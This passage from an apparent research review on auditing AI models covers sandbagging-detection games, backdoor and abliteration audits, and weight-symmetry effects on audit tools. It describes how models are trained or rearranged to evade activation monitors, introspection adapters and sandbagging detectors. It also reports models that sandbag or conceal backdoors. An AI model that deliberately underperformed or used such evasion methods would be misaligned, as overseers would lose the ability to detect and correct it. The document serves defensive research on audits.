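In phase one, the team was right about one model out of five, which is worse than guessing. It flagged all three harmless models and concluded that Cedar, a sandbagger, was the only model fit to deploy. Its correct verdict on Oak was partly luck, since it was most suspicious of Oak's results on a reasoning test where Oak was not sandbagging. The numbers in the table are probably more extreme than the team's real beliefs, because the rules rewarded confident answers.

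Many of the mistakes came from relying on transcripts and prompts. Cedar's errors looked like those of a weaker model, so the team could not tell from the transcripts that they were deliberate. Different harmless models improved with different prompts, and the team never found a reliable way to tell suspicious improvement from the ordinary kind. Yew was the trusted comparison model with extra layers that did nothing. The team expected a larger model to be more capable and became suspicious when Yew was not.

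The probes did better. Their scores were clearly raised on Cedar across many tests, but not consistently on any other model. The blue team didn't trust the probes enough to act on this result. The probes had also fired on harmless habits of speech. They failed on Oak and raised a false alarm on Maple, which would have disappeared if the team had compared Maple's scores with those from a larger and more varied set of ordinary conversations.

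In phase two, the team fine-tuned every model except Yew on one correct worked answer from a test and measured how much the model's score rose. This exposed Cedar, which improved greatly on many tests. The team ran out of time to try the method on Oak with the hacking challenges, where Oak would have improved by about 35 percentage points, and wrongly became less suspicious of it. Baobab was harmless but gained ten points on a science test, so the team continued to suspect it. Two of the team's five final verdicts were correct.

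In an earlier practice game, the red team made little effort to deceive the blue team, which caught one of two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other and raised no false alarms. One blue team and ten models are too few to estimate error rates, but the contrast suggests that results on easy model organisms can make an audit look much better than it is.

### A later test with an introspection adapter

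Shenoy and colleagues later attached an introspection adapter to Cedar and Oak, and 33.0% of the resulting answers included a claim of some kind of deliberate underperformance. The rate was 15.8% for AuditBench models, which do not sandbag.

There are several reasons to treat this as a weak signal:

- The details were wrong. A typical report was that the model would answer questions about current events incorrectly unless the prompt contained a password. This resembled the adapter's own training examples and did not match what either model did. The researchers counted any claim of underperformance as a success.
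- The comparison models all had other hidden behaviours. The game's three harmless models could not serve as controls, because they started from different base models and the adapter did not fit them.
- The adapter had learned from sandbagging models that also used passwords. It might have been responding to some other similarity in how the models were trained.
- The researchers chose this version of the adapter partly because including sandbagging in its training improved its results on these same two models.

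Asking Cedar and Oak more questions would measure their rates more precisely, but it would not show how much the rate varies among harmless models, which is the main unknown. If some harmless models also reach 33%, an auditor can't use the adapter to tell them from sandbaggers.

### Finding the altered model of two

In a differential audit, the auditor receives two similar models and must say which has the undesired behaviour. *Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025) reports six rounds of such audits, the first two with small image classifiers and the rest with language models. The red team, which supplied the models, also gave hints to imitate the partial clues that users of a faulty model might notice.

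In the first round, a small red triangle made one classifier label any image a truck. The blue team slightly changed images to increase the classifiers' errors and compared the effect on the two models. This identified the altered model 82% of the time, and 100% of the time when a hint led the team to look only at trucks, but it never revealed the triangle. Adding random noise to images gave 58%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and a method that searched for influential changes inside the network gave 43%. The image-changing method also got every pair right in the second round, in which only one model in each pair had been trained to resist such changes.

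These methods did not transfer well to language models. In the third round, black-box prompts were enough to extract secret instructions given to one model along with its input. In the fourth, one model had learned to promise cures for incurable diseases. The blue team saw that this model had a LoRA adapter and followed a hint to ask for stories about cancer patients, which tended to end happily, but it still did not identify what the model had learned. In the fifth, a model promoted a laundry brand, and suitable prompts revealed this when most attempts to study its internals failed. In the last, the red team had tried to remove one model's knowledge of Harry Potter. The blue team discovered this only after a strong hint, by comparing how well the two models predicted text.

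The two-model game is easier than a platform's task. The auditor knows that exactly one model is bad, so it never has to decide whether both are harmless. The two models are also closely matched, which makes their differences easier to interpret. A platform comparing an upload with its base model would also see every change made by legitimate fine-tuning. Finding a LoRA adapter would not help it, because most legitimate uploads contain one.

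### What the models were trained to hide from

AuditBench's training against confession targeted only the models' responses, so the models were not trained to mislead an activation oracle or an introspection adapter. The training may have changed some internal evidence as a side effect, which could be why white-box tools did worse on KTO models. Sheshadri and colleagues also chose the tools' settings using 12 of the 56 models, so the tools were partly adjusted to them. The 59% and 44% success rates are therefore for models trained to hide their behaviour in conversation, and an adaptive adversary could do more than that.

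The sandbagging game tested something closer to an adaptive adversary, but only against black-box methods. Taylor and colleagues let the red team train its models against methods like those it expected the blue team to use on the models' outputs. They prohibited training against detectors that read activations, because earlier work had shown that such training could defeat these detectors and they wanted to test a weaker opponent. The probes did better than methods based on transcripts and prompts, but the comparison is unfair because the probes faced a weaker attack. The red team could still give its models habits that it guessed would confuse a probe, and these habits caused false alarms.

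## What happens when the model's owner optimises against the audit?

The rules of the sandbagging game barred the red team from training its models against the probes, but someone who uploads a model to a public platform faces no such rule. Hurtado tested this situation in the most detail, building an audit for abliterated models, measuring how well it worked on public uploads, and then looking for ways to defeat it.

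### Measuring what is left of refusal

Hurtado's audit adds two scores. The rank-one energy, E₁, measures how concentrated a weight change is. A model that refuses harmful requests must process them differently from harmless ones, and the refusal activation gap, ρ, measures how much of that difference remains after someone modifies the model.

The auditor uses 500 pairs of prompts. Each pair has a harmful and a harmless request that cover similar topics and open with the same verb, so they differ mainly in whether a model should refuse. The auditor runs the reference model on every prompt and records the activations at the last token. At each layer, the auditor subtracts the average harmless activation from the average harmful one and rescales the result to length one to get a direction r. The auditor computes r from the reference model alone, so an uploader's changes can't affect it.

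The auditor then measures both models along these directions:

gap(M) = average over the middle third of layers of (h_harmful − h_harmless) · r

ρ = gap(audited model) / gap(reference model)

Here h_harmful and h_harmless are model M's average activations at a layer for harmful and harmless prompts. If the averages are 8 units apart in the reference model and 2 units apart in the upload, ρ is 0.25. ρ stays near 1 when the refusal mechanism is intact and falls towards 0 as someone removes it.

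Dividing by the reference model's gap puts model families with differently sized activations on one scale. AMS, an earlier scanner, can measure the separation in the suspect model without a reference model. Used that way, it caught 35% of the altered models in families left out of its calibration, while ρ caught 83%. But ρ also flagged 27% of harmless models, compared with 6% for AMS.

ρ can miss an altered model because it follows only one direction per layer. Some newer abliteration tools remove refusals along several directions at once, which can leave part of the gap in place. Models that reason in writing before they answer cause a different problem. They may decide whether to refuse during the reasoning, after the point at which ρ takes its measurement. Both kinds of altered model still have a concentrated weight change, so E₁ stays high.

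ρ in turn makes up for E₁'s inability to tell removing refusals from restoring them. When Hurtado took an abliterated model that refused 12% of harmful requests and hardened it until it refused all of them, its E₁ was still 1.0.

### Adding the two scores

A low ρ is suspicious and so is a high E₁, and the two vary by different amounts. Hurtado therefore standardises them before adding. A standardised score, z, is the number of standard deviations by which a value exceeds the average of some comparison group:

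s = z(−ρ) + z(E₁)

Suppose that ρ averages 0.7 in the comparison group with a standard deviation of 0.3, and E₁ averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Four invented uploads would then score as follows:

| Upload | ρ | E₁ | z(−ρ) | z(E₁) | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary abliteration | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Refusals removed along several directions | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Harmless merge of several models | 1.0 | 0.9 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
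| Harmless fine-tune | 1.0 | 0.3 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

With a threshold of 1.5, the audit sorts all four correctly. E₁ alone gives the first three the same score.

### Results on public models

Hurtado tested the audit on 57 public models with their refusals removed and 37 harmless ones. They came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, and from a fourth family of Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained further. Another AI model read each upload's answers to harmful prompts and classified the upload as altered or not. A second judge from a different developer agreed with the first 93% of the time on the 59 models for which Hurtado had saved answers.

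| Score | AUROC | Altered models flagged | Harmless models flagged | Balanced accuracy on an unseen family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ alone | 0.84 | 63% | 14% | 0.78 |
| E₁ alone | 0.90 | 90% | 22% | 0.81 |
| Sum | 0.95 | 93% | 14% | 0.89 |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of altered models that the audit flags and the share of harmless models that it clears. For the last column, Hurtado set the threshold on three families and applied it to the fourth, repeating this so that each family was held out once. With these thresholds, the combined score flagged 90% of altered models and 11% of harmless ones.

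The sum is clearly better than ρ. Its advantage over E₁ is less certain, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference in AUROC runs from 0.005 to 0.09. The test on unseen families is easier than it sounds, because two of the four families are versions of Qwen. Hurtado also left out 14 models that were labelled "uncensored" but still refused harmful requests. A platform would have to handle those models too.

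*Cleave* (2026) describes a check of the weights that did even better on public models and takes under 15 seconds per model on an ordinary processor. The check perfectly separated 23 abliterated models from 21 harmless ones across six model families, and the lowest score for an abliterated model was about three times the highest score for a harmless one. However, finding no false alarms in 21 harmless models is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 13%.

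### Most flags would be wrong

The share of correct flags depends heavily on how many uploads are altered in the first place. If π is that proportion, d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate, then

share of flags that are correct = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

In the earlier example, where 1% of 10,000 uploads were altered, Hurtado's detection rate of 93% and false-positive rate of 14% mean that only about 6% of flagged uploads would be altered ones (0.0093 / (0.0093 + 0.1386)).

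One per cent is a realistic figure for the share of models with safeguards removed. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 12,360 Hugging Face repositories connected with removing safeguards, published between January 2024 and March 2026. That is about 0.5% of the 2,669,509 public model repositories that *Learning From the Best* (2026) counted there on 28 February 2026. The proportion is higher for language models alone, where *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000, or about 1.7%. If the true share were 0.5%, 3% of the audit's flags would be correct, rising to 10% if it were 1.7%.

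These estimates mostly cover models that people could find without an audit. 10a Labs found its repositories by searching for keywords and checking the uploads of known producers. Nobody knows how many altered models people upload under innocent descriptions, and a platform would most need the audit to find those.

About two thirds of the repositories that 10a Labs identified held compressed copies of models that someone else had altered. But Hurtado's harmless test set contained no compressed models, so the false positive rate for them is unknown.

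### Why the reference model has to be trustworthy

Both of Hurtado's scores compare the upload with a reference model, so neither can detect a fault that the two models share. In the extreme case, where the auditor compares a model with itself, ΔW is zero and ρ is exactly 1, whatever the model does.

An honest mistake in choosing the reference does much less damage than a dishonest choice. In the earlier Qwen3 example, choosing an older but clean version of the right model lowered E₁ without hiding the edit. But when Hurtado tested two altered models against references that were also altered, both models passed. The uploader would not have to train anything, so this failure takes less work to exploit than any weakness in the scores.

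A platform should therefore choose the reference itself and confirm where it came from, for example by checking the publisher's signature. Hurtado also suggests auditing the reference for missing refusals, though he has not tested this. That audit would need its own reference, so the auditor eventually has to trust a model for reasons other than its audit score.

### A model trained to pass

Hurtado optimised one model, a Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, against the detector. The model passed the audit and still gave unsafe answers to all 20 harmful test prompts. This shows that such evasion is possible, but not how difficult it would be with a larger model or another model family.

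The model lost little of its ability when it was changed to evade the audit. It scored 58% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 59% for the original model, and 51% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, compared with 57%. Hurtado describes these losses as similar to those of public abliterations, which people download anyway. The need to keep the model useful therefore did little to constrain this adversary, although a six-point loss in maths could matter to someone selling a tax assistant. The work also needed little hardware, since Hurtado ran all his experiments on a single workstation.

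Ordinary training did not have the same effect. Hurtado checked six Qwen models that had lost their refusals through conventional fine-tuning, and their E₁ stayed high. The audit missed four of the 57 public models, so an uploader who knows nothing about it can still pass by chance. Passing reliably, however, seems to take deliberate effort.

The evading model answered harmful requests openly, so a platform would have caught it with the much simpler test of asking it a few. An auditor looking for missing refusals can therefore back up the internal scores by questioning the model. Questioning doesn't work for a backdoor with an unknown trigger, which is where an auditor has the most reason to examine the internals and where a successful evasion would do the most damage.

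### Evasion of other defences

According to *Symmetry Defeats Auditing* (2026), an owner's changes to the weights cut detection by introspection adapters from 100% to 0–20% on seven fine-tuned models. The models' outputs stayed essentially the same, with no real loss of ability. Difficult test cases can't explain the drop, because the adapter's original 100% on these models was far above its 59% on AuditBench. The researchers expect other tools that read internal states to be vulnerable too, but they tested only introspection adapters.

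Activation monitors, which check a model's activations while it runs, have also failed against models that learned to evade them. In *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* (2026), monitors that were almost perfect on ordinary responses caught only 4% of evasive ones, and 15% after the researchers refitted them to the evading model. Refitting them on confirmed examples of evasion raised detection to 99%, but the researchers point out that a defender who has such examples has already caught the model by some other means.

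In *RL-Obfuscation* (2025), models with 7 to 14 billion parameters learned to evade some monitor designs but not others. Model size made little difference within that range, which is some reason to doubt that only very small models can learn to evade monitors.

Audits based only on a model's text can fail in the same way. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (2026) examines an audit that looks for wording typical of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The audit's AUROC fell from 0.978 to 0.549, barely better than guessing, after the researchers adapted a three-billion-parameter model to evade it. The adapted model still sandbagged, scoring 2% on school maths problems, about half of which it could otherwise answer. The study tested its other detectors only against fixed attacks, so their results are not comparable.

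Two defences have held up, though under weaker attacks. *Cleave*'s audit caught every altered model when the researchers tried to disguise the edits, up to the point where the disguise changed the weights more than ordinary fine-tuning does. They tested only one kind of disguise. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) presents a method for flagging inputs that trigger a backdoor. The method remained nearly perfect on a language model built to evade detectors that read activations, but the model's makers had not tried to evade this method.

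An uploader who has beaten one detector may therefore still fail another, so a platform could run several different audits and keep some private. It could not rely on the extra audits, however, because the evasive models in *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* also got past monitors for concepts their training had not covered.

### Useful for triage, unsafe to rely on

Hurtado presents his audit as triage, a way of deciding which uploads people should examine first. His example with 10,000 uploads supports this use, since reviewers would find 93 of the 100 altered models by examining only 1,479. A platform has few better options once a model is public. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists technical monitoring of publicly hosted derivatives among the ways to discover misuse that a developer can't observe directly, but describes monitoring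 after release as underdeveloped.

Treating a pass as evidence of safety would be a mistake, because owners can optimise altered models to pass. In the same example, only seven of the 8,521 models that pass are altered. If the owners of five of the 100 altered models had optimised them to pass, the audit would catch about 88 of the other 95, and around 12 altered models would get through, including those five. The optimised models would make up 5% of all altered models but more than 40% of those that pass. Their owners may well be more dangerous than the careless uploaders the audit catches.

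Enforcement could also lower the detection rate. Hurtado measured his 93% on public abliterations, whose uploaders rarely try to hide them. If a platform deleted whatever the audit flagged, uploaders would have a reason to learn how the audit works. Using a flag only to start a review weakens that incentive but doesn't remove it.

Mistakes are also hard to reverse, because deleting an original uncensored model leaves repackaged copies in place. 10a Labs found that other people repackage each original 2.4 times on average, often under separate accounts.

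The danger is smaller when a developer audits its own model in good faith to find accidental faults, because it doesn't want to defeat its own audit. An outside auditor who depends on the developer for access to the model can't assume this good faith.

Many studies leave out adaptive adversaries. *MechAudit-40* (2026) covers white-box audits across 40 kinds of attack, but only with non-adaptive adversaries, as a first step. The table shows how hard researchers have tried to defeat each defence. "Never tested this way" means that no study discussed here included an owner who optimised a model against that defence.

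| Defence | Strongest adversary tested | Result | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurtado's two-signal audit | Owner who optimised against both signals | Evaded; unsafe on 20 of 20 prompts | One model, 1.5 billion parameters |
| Introspection adapters, in *Symmetry Defeats Auditing* | Owner who changed the weights to evade them | Detection fell from 100% to 0–20% | Seven fine-tuned models |
| Activation monitors, in *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* | Model trained to evade monitors | 4% caught; 15% after refitting | Monitors for concepts not covered in training |
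| Activation monitors, in *RL-Obfuscation* | Model trained to evade monitors | Some designs evaded, others held | 7 to 14 billion parameters |
| Text audit, in *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* | Owner who adapted the model to the audit | AUROC fell from 0.978 to 0.549 | Mainly one model, 3 billion parameters |
| *Cleave*'s weight audit | Owner who disguised the edit in one way | Held within the tested range | 44 public models in the ordinary test |
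| Human auditors, in the game run by Taylor and colleagues | Red team that trained against text-based methods but not against probes | One of five models judged correctly, then two of five | Sandbagging models of 70 billion parameters |
| Functional attribution | Never tested this way; backdoor built to evade other detectors | Nearly perfect AUROC | One obfuscated language model |
| LoRA scanner by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | Never tested this way; ordinary backdoors | 100% accuracy on the researchers' own adapters | 2 to 3 billion parameters |
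| WeightWatch | Never tested this way; Zhong and Raghunathan say it is not robust | 93–100% of triggered conversations flagged in eight of nine set-ups | Nine backdoor set-ups |
| Activation oracles and sparse autoencoders, in tests by Sheshadri and colleagues | Never tested this way; models trained not to confess | White-box tools averaged almost four points below chat alone on the KTO models | 56 models of 70 billion parameters |
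| Natural language autoencoders | Never tested this way; model that had learned to conceal its motive | Motive found in 12–15% of attempts | One version of Claude Haiku 3.5 |
| White-box audits in *MechAudit-40* | Never tested this way; non-adaptive attacks | Measures only transfer to unfamiliar attacks | 40 kinds of attack |

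## Does an audit read what a network computes or only how its weights are arranged?

The seven models in *Symmetry Defeats Auditing* gave essentially the same outputs after their owner changed the weights, yet introspection adapters mostly stopped detecting their behaviour. This can happen because many different sets of weights make a network compute exactly the same thing. The auditor wants to know what the network computes, but a tool that reads weights or activations receives numbers that also depend on which set the owner used. If those differences affect the tool's verdict, the same network can pass the audit with one set of weights and fail with another.

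### One neuron, two sets of weights

A neuron in a simple network multiplies its input by a weight, adds a constant (the bias), and passes the result through a fixed function. One common function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. An outgoing weight then multiplies the result. Consider two such neurons:

3·ReLU(2x + 1) and 0.75·ReLU(8x + 4)

The expressions 3 × ReLU(2x + 1) and 0.75 × ReLU(8x + 4) are equal for every x. At x = 1, both give 9 (3 × 3 and 0.75 × 12), and at x = −1, both give 0. They always agree because 8x + 4 is four times 2x + 1, multiplying ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, and 0.75 is a quarter of 3. Replacing one set of weights with the other is a function-preserving transformation.

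A scanner that measured the size of the weights would treat these neurons very differently. The squares of the three numbers add up to 14 in one case and about 80.6 in the other. To remove the difference, an auditor can divide the incoming weights by their length and multiply the outgoing weight by the same amount:

| | 3·ReLU(2x + 1) | 0.75·ReLU(8x + 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming weight and bias | (2, 1) | (8, 4) |
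| Their length | 2.24 | 8.94 |
| Incoming, normalised | (0.89, 0.45) | (0.89, 0.45) |
| Outgoing, normalised | 6.71 | 6.71 |

The normalised version is a canonical form, one standard way of writing weights that have many equivalent versions. Neurons in the same layer can also swap places if their connections move with them, so a layer of 32 neurons has about 2.6 × 10³⁵ equivalent orderings. Sorting the normalised neurons by their values reduces these to one standard order.

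*A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes all the weight settings that compute the same function as an equivalence class. It gives other ways to change the weights without leaving the class, such as adding the same constant to all of a classifier's final scores, which leaves its probabilities unchanged.

A canonical form accounts only for the equivalences its designer has listed. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) points out that some equivalences depend on the particular values of the weights. If two neurons have identical incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters, so outgoing weights of 1 and 2 can become 0 and 3. Normalising and sorting would still give these two equivalent networks different canonical forms.

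### A test on networks that store pictures

In *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers* (November 2026), Cha, Kim and colleagues tested how much this matters to weight readers, which are programs that classify networks from their weights. The networks they used were neural fields. Each field stores one picture by taking a position as input and outputting what the picture shows there. They trained 480 fields, each with a single layer of 32 ReLU neurons, to store six kinds of shape, and then trained several weight readers to name the shape.

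For each of 120 test fields, they made an equivalent version by reordering the neurons and rescaling each one by a power of two between 1/16 and 16. They checked that both versions produced the same picture, then ran every reader on both.

| What the program reads | Accuracy, original weights | Accuracy, equivalent weights | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary statistics of the weights | 96.7% | 24.2% | 75.0% |
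| The same statistics after normalising | 97.5% | 97.5% | 0% |
| The neurons as an unordered set | 96.7% | 20.0% | 80.8% |
| An unordered set, with equivalent versions in training | 100% | 95.0% | 5.0% |
| The full list of weights in canonical form | 71.7% | 71.7% | 0% |
| The field's outputs at 81 positions | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Guessing among six shapes would give about 17%. The statistics reader got 87 fields wrong that it had previously got right, and corrected none of its earlier mistakes. The shapes could still be recovered, since a reader of the outputs got every field right. The statistics reader had apparently relied on how training happened to scale the weights, which reliably indicated the shape only if nobody rescaled them. It ignored the order of the neurons, but this helped little because their scales could still change.

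An auditor could not have predicted any of this from the 96.7% score on the original weights. A scanner's accuracy on ordinary uploads therefore doesn't show whether it would give the same verdicts on equivalent versions of them.

### Accuracy can hide changed answers

An invariance test runs an audit on a model and on an equivalent copy, and checks whether the verdict stays the same. Comparing accuracy on the two versions isn't enough, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel. Let r be the share of answers that go from right to wrong, u the share that go from wrong to right, and q the share that go from one wrong answer to another. Then

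change in accuracy = u − r

disagreement = r + u + q

Cha and colleagues ran the same kind of test on 200 fields that stored handwritten digits. The unordered-set reader trained on equivalent versions lost 10.5 percentage points of accuracy, but 76 of its 200 answers changed: 38 from right to wrong, 17 from wrong to right, and 21 from one wrong digit to another.

HiddenProbe, a reader published by other researchers that uses a network's intermediate activations, is a second example. Its test set was 10,000 fields storing photographs. These fields use sine functions instead of ReLU, so reversing the sign of everything that enters and leaves a neuron does not change the picture. Doing this changed 10.5% of HiddenProbe's answers, even though its accuracy rose by 0.1 points. A platform can't rely on an average like that, because an uploader needs only one favourable verdict on one model.

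Low disagreement does not prove quality either. A program that labels every shape a circle never changes its answer, but it is correct only about one time in six.

Some audits, including any that rely on text a model generates, give different answers each time they run, so the tester needs repeated answers on both the original and the equivalent copy. Repeating only the original, then subtracting its rate of disagreement with itself from the rate of disagreement between versions, can miss a change. Suppose an audit picks at random among six answers for the original but always gives one of them, "circle", for the copy. Both disagreement rates are 5/6, so the subtraction gives zero even though the audit behaves very differently on the two versions.

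Cha and colleagues asked two language models, Astra and Sol, to name shapes from printed weights, three times for each of the two versions. Each model's accuracy fell by about seven points between versions. A stricter test of whether the whole pattern of answers had changed was inconclusive, because there were so few repeats and both models often contradicted themselves on identical input.

### Making the verdict depend on the function

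Canonical forms guarantee that the verdict can't change under the rearrangements they cover, but not that it will be useful. In the shape test, the full list of weights in canonical form and the normalised statistics were both perfectly stable, but the list gave 71.7% accuracy and the statistics gave 97.5%. Sorting may partly explain the list's lower accuracy, because a tiny change in one weight can move a neuron to a different place in the list. The reader also has to be trained on canonical inputs, or they will differ from its training data.

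In a starker case, Cha and colleagues gave a reader of digit fields the neurons' responses in canonical order, together with the outgoing weights and the final bias. These numbers determine the field's output exactly, yet the reader scored only 38.7%. When they did the last multiplication and addition themselves and trained a second reader on the resulting outputs, it scored 81.5%. The two readers differed in size, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean, but the first reader's lower score clearly wasn't due to missing information.

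An auditor can also leave the weights as they are and compute features that are the same for all versions of a network that compute the same function. In a transformer's attention block, for instance, the query and key matrices affect the result only through their product. If the matrices were single numbers, 2 and 3 would give the same result as 6 and 1, and any feature computed from the product, 6, would be the same for both pairs. The adapter scanner by Pitzalis and colleagues has limited protection of this kind, because the singular values of ΔW = BA don't depend on how someone splits ΔW into B and A.

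*SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) builds such features for language models of about seven billion parameters. It uses singular values and eigenvalues of products of the query and key matrices. These values stay the same when someone reorders coordinates or remaps the two matrices in compensating ways. The features are meant to prove that one model descends from another, so they should barely change when someone fine-tunes the model. An audit has to detect what fine-tuning added, so an invariant feature that is excellent for checking a claimed reference model can be nearly useless for finding a backdoor.

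Each invariant feature also removes only the dependence it was designed to remove. In another of the photograph tests, Cha and colleagues shifted the biases of sine neurons by one whole period, which leaves the neurons' outputs unchanged. The accuracy of one version of HiddenProbe fell from 30.0% to 21.9%. With features unaffected by whole-period shifts, it scored 29.3% and the shift changed none of its answers, but reversing signs still changed 19.1% of them. The answers stopped changing only after the researchers made the features unaffected by sign reversals too, with accuracy at 28.7%.

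Training on equivalent versions is easier but gives only partial protection. On the photographs, it kept accuracy at about 30% after a one-period shift, but 18.0% of the answers changed. A three-period shift changed 43.5% of them. Partial protection helps least against an adversary, who can search for an arrangement of the weights that still gets past it.

### What reading the outputs can establish

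An audit that uses only a network's outputs can't be misled by rearranged weights, since the outputs stay the same. In *Finite Probes Suffice*, Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026) prove that a limited number of outputs can identify the whole function if the network is built from sufficiently smooth functions. If such a network has q adjustable parameters, its outputs on almost any 2q + 1 inputs are enough to distinguish any two functions it can represent. For a model with eight billion parameters, that would be about 16 billion inputs. The theorem also assumes inputs that can vary continuously, unlike text.

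No finite number is enough for ReLU networks. Suppose an auditor tests a network at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function

100·[ReLU(x − 0.42) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.45) + ReLU(x − 0.48)]

is zero at every one of those points, but rises to 3 at x = 0.45. Three neurons are enough to make a bump that fits between any two test points. Sarangi and colleagues do prove an approximate guarantee: with enough randomly chosen inputs, a network that matches another on all of them is probably close to it on average. A backdoor can satisfy that guarantee, because its trigger may be so rare that it hardly affects the average.

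An auditor who reads intermediate activations needs fewer inputs. For certain smooth networks, slightly more inputs than there are neurons in the widest layer are enough. But activations depend on how the weights are arranged, as the tests of HiddenProbe showed. Outputs are stable under rearrangement but reveal only what the chosen inputs bring out, while internal values reveal more but need some correction for how the owner arranged the weights.

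### Matching the coordinates of two models

That correction matters most when an audit compares two models number by number. Both of Hurtado's scores, for example, rely on numbers at the same position in the upload and the reference having the same role. In the single-neuron example, subtracting (2, 1) from (8, 4) and 3 from 0.75 gives (6, 3) and −2.25, a large difference even though both sets of weights compute the same function.

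An auditor can try to match each coordinate in the upload to its counterpart in the reference and undo the rearrangement before auditing. Sweeney (2026) studies this for the residual stream in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*. Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and many other models rescale that stream with a step called RMSNorm, which allows coordinates to swap places and reverse sign. The auditor runs both models on the same text and measures the correlation between each coordinate in one and each coordinate in the other. An algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the strongest total correlation, ignoring sign. The sign of each pair's correlation shows whether the coordinate was reversed.

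Sweeney rearranged models with seven and eight billion parameters and kept a record of the changes. This method recovered every coordinate and sign. A version that looked only for positive correlations recovered about half. On a smaller model, 22 tokens of text were enough.

Recovering the rearrangement can also make a tool work again. A LoRA adapter for judging the sentiment of film reviews scored 94.5% on its original Qwen model and 62.2% when Sweeney attached it, unchanged, to a rearranged copy. After he converted the adapter to the copy's coordinates, it scored 94.4%. Probes, sparse autoencoders and introspection adapters depend on coordinates in the same way, so an auditor might be able to convert them too. Sweeney tested conversion with sparse autoencoders and steering directions but not with a complete audit.

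The perfect results apply to two models that compute the same function. A real upload computes something different from its reference, and the results then depend on how the models are related:

- **Ordinary fine-tuned versions of one base model** kept 96.2% to 100% of their coordinates in place. They rarely need a correction, and an unnecessary one can do harm. A sparse autoencoder moved from a Qwen base model to its mathematics version had an error of 0.67 with the coordinates left alone and 0.94 with a fitted match.
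- **Models that someone rearranged and then trained further** were harder. After 1,500 training steps, matching pairs of finished Qwen models directly recovered 60% of coordinates on average, with wide variation. Following the changes through saved intermediate versions recovered 91%, but an uploader has no reason to supply those versions.
- **Separately pretrained models**, such as Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, had no overall match that worked. The best one-to-one match predicted activations worse than always guessing the average would. Only 0.5% to 3.1% of coordinates paired up consistently across different kinds of text.

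A one-to-one match also can't undo changes that blend coordinates together, as some compression methods do. An auditor can't deduce the match from what two models compute, either. Sweeney proves this by showing that rearranging one of the models changes the correct match without changing what that model computes.

The fine-tuning result suggests an easy check for platforms, which is to compare an upload's coordinates with those of its supposed base model. If they don't line up, the uploader may have named the wrong base or rearranged the weights. A mismatch justifies a closer look but doesn't prove bad intent.

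### Scores based on gradients

White-box auditors can also treat a large gradient for a component's weights as a sign that the component matters, but these gradients depend on how the weights are arranged too. At x = 1, raising the outgoing weight of 3·ReLU(2x + 1) increases the output at a rate of 3. For 0.75·ReLU(8x + 4), which computes the same function, the rate is 12.

Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, tested whether decisions based on such scores change when the weights are rescaled without changing any prediction. Kim ranked attention heads in small text classifiers by the size of their gradients, before and after rescaling. Across 66 tests, the two rankings had a median of one head in common among their top three.

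The effect on later decisions was sometimes severe. Kim removed the 22 heads with the lowest scores from each of two equivalent versions of a sentiment classifier. The two lists of removed heads differed in four heads. After pruning, one version was right 94.84% of the time and the other 50.92%, which is close to guessing.

Kim also proves that an owner who can rescale each head independently can get any ranking they want from an equivalent version of the network, provided none of the relevant gradients is zero. The owner can also make the scores as large as they like. Kim studied pruning, private training and adapter compression rather than searches for hidden behaviour, but the proof applies to any audit that treats the raw size of a weight gradient as evidence of what a component does.

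An auditor can repair this in three ways. The first is to multiply the size of each weight by the size of its gradient, which cancels the scale. A weight of 3 with a gradient of 3 gives 9, and so does a weight of 0.75 with a gradient of 12. The second is to balance the paired matrices before computing gradients, and the third is to switch off each head and measure how the output changes. All three repairs selected the same top three heads in each of the 66 tests. Consistent choices can still be poor, however, and Kim found that removing consistently chosen heads sometimes damaged accuracy.

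Gradients with respect to the input depend only on the function the network computes, so an auditor can use them without correction to search for inputs that cause bad behaviour.

### From small image networks to language models

Language models have equivalent versions too. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) derives those of transformers from their separate components. In *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models*, Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) extend the analysis to a complete language model, from the layer that reads tokens to the one that scores the next token. They prove that the transformations they list preserve the function, but state that the list is incomplete, so a canonical form based on it would not be guaranteed to cover every equivalent version. Sweeney checked real models of up to eight billion parameters and found that rearranging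 their weights changed their output scores by about 0.0001 at most, which is rounding error.

The size of the effect in the image tests doesn't generalize to other audit tools. The drop from 96.7% to 24.2% came from networks with one hidden layer and a reader based on simple statistics. Even among image networks, the effect varied widely. A one-period shift lowered the accuracy of the published version of HiddenProbe by 0.2 points, and a three-period shift lowered it by 3.4. The single-neuron example also depends on ReLU, which many current language models don't use. The effect has to be measured for each audit tool, after confirming that the altered copy still gives the same outputs at the numerical precision in use.

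An audit's sensitivity to how weights are arranged can matter even without an adversary. Kim notes that common compression software rescales or rotates weights to make a model easier to store, in ways not intended to change what the model computes. An auditor checking compressed uploads may therefore find unfamiliar arrangements that come from compression rather than an attempt to evade the audit.

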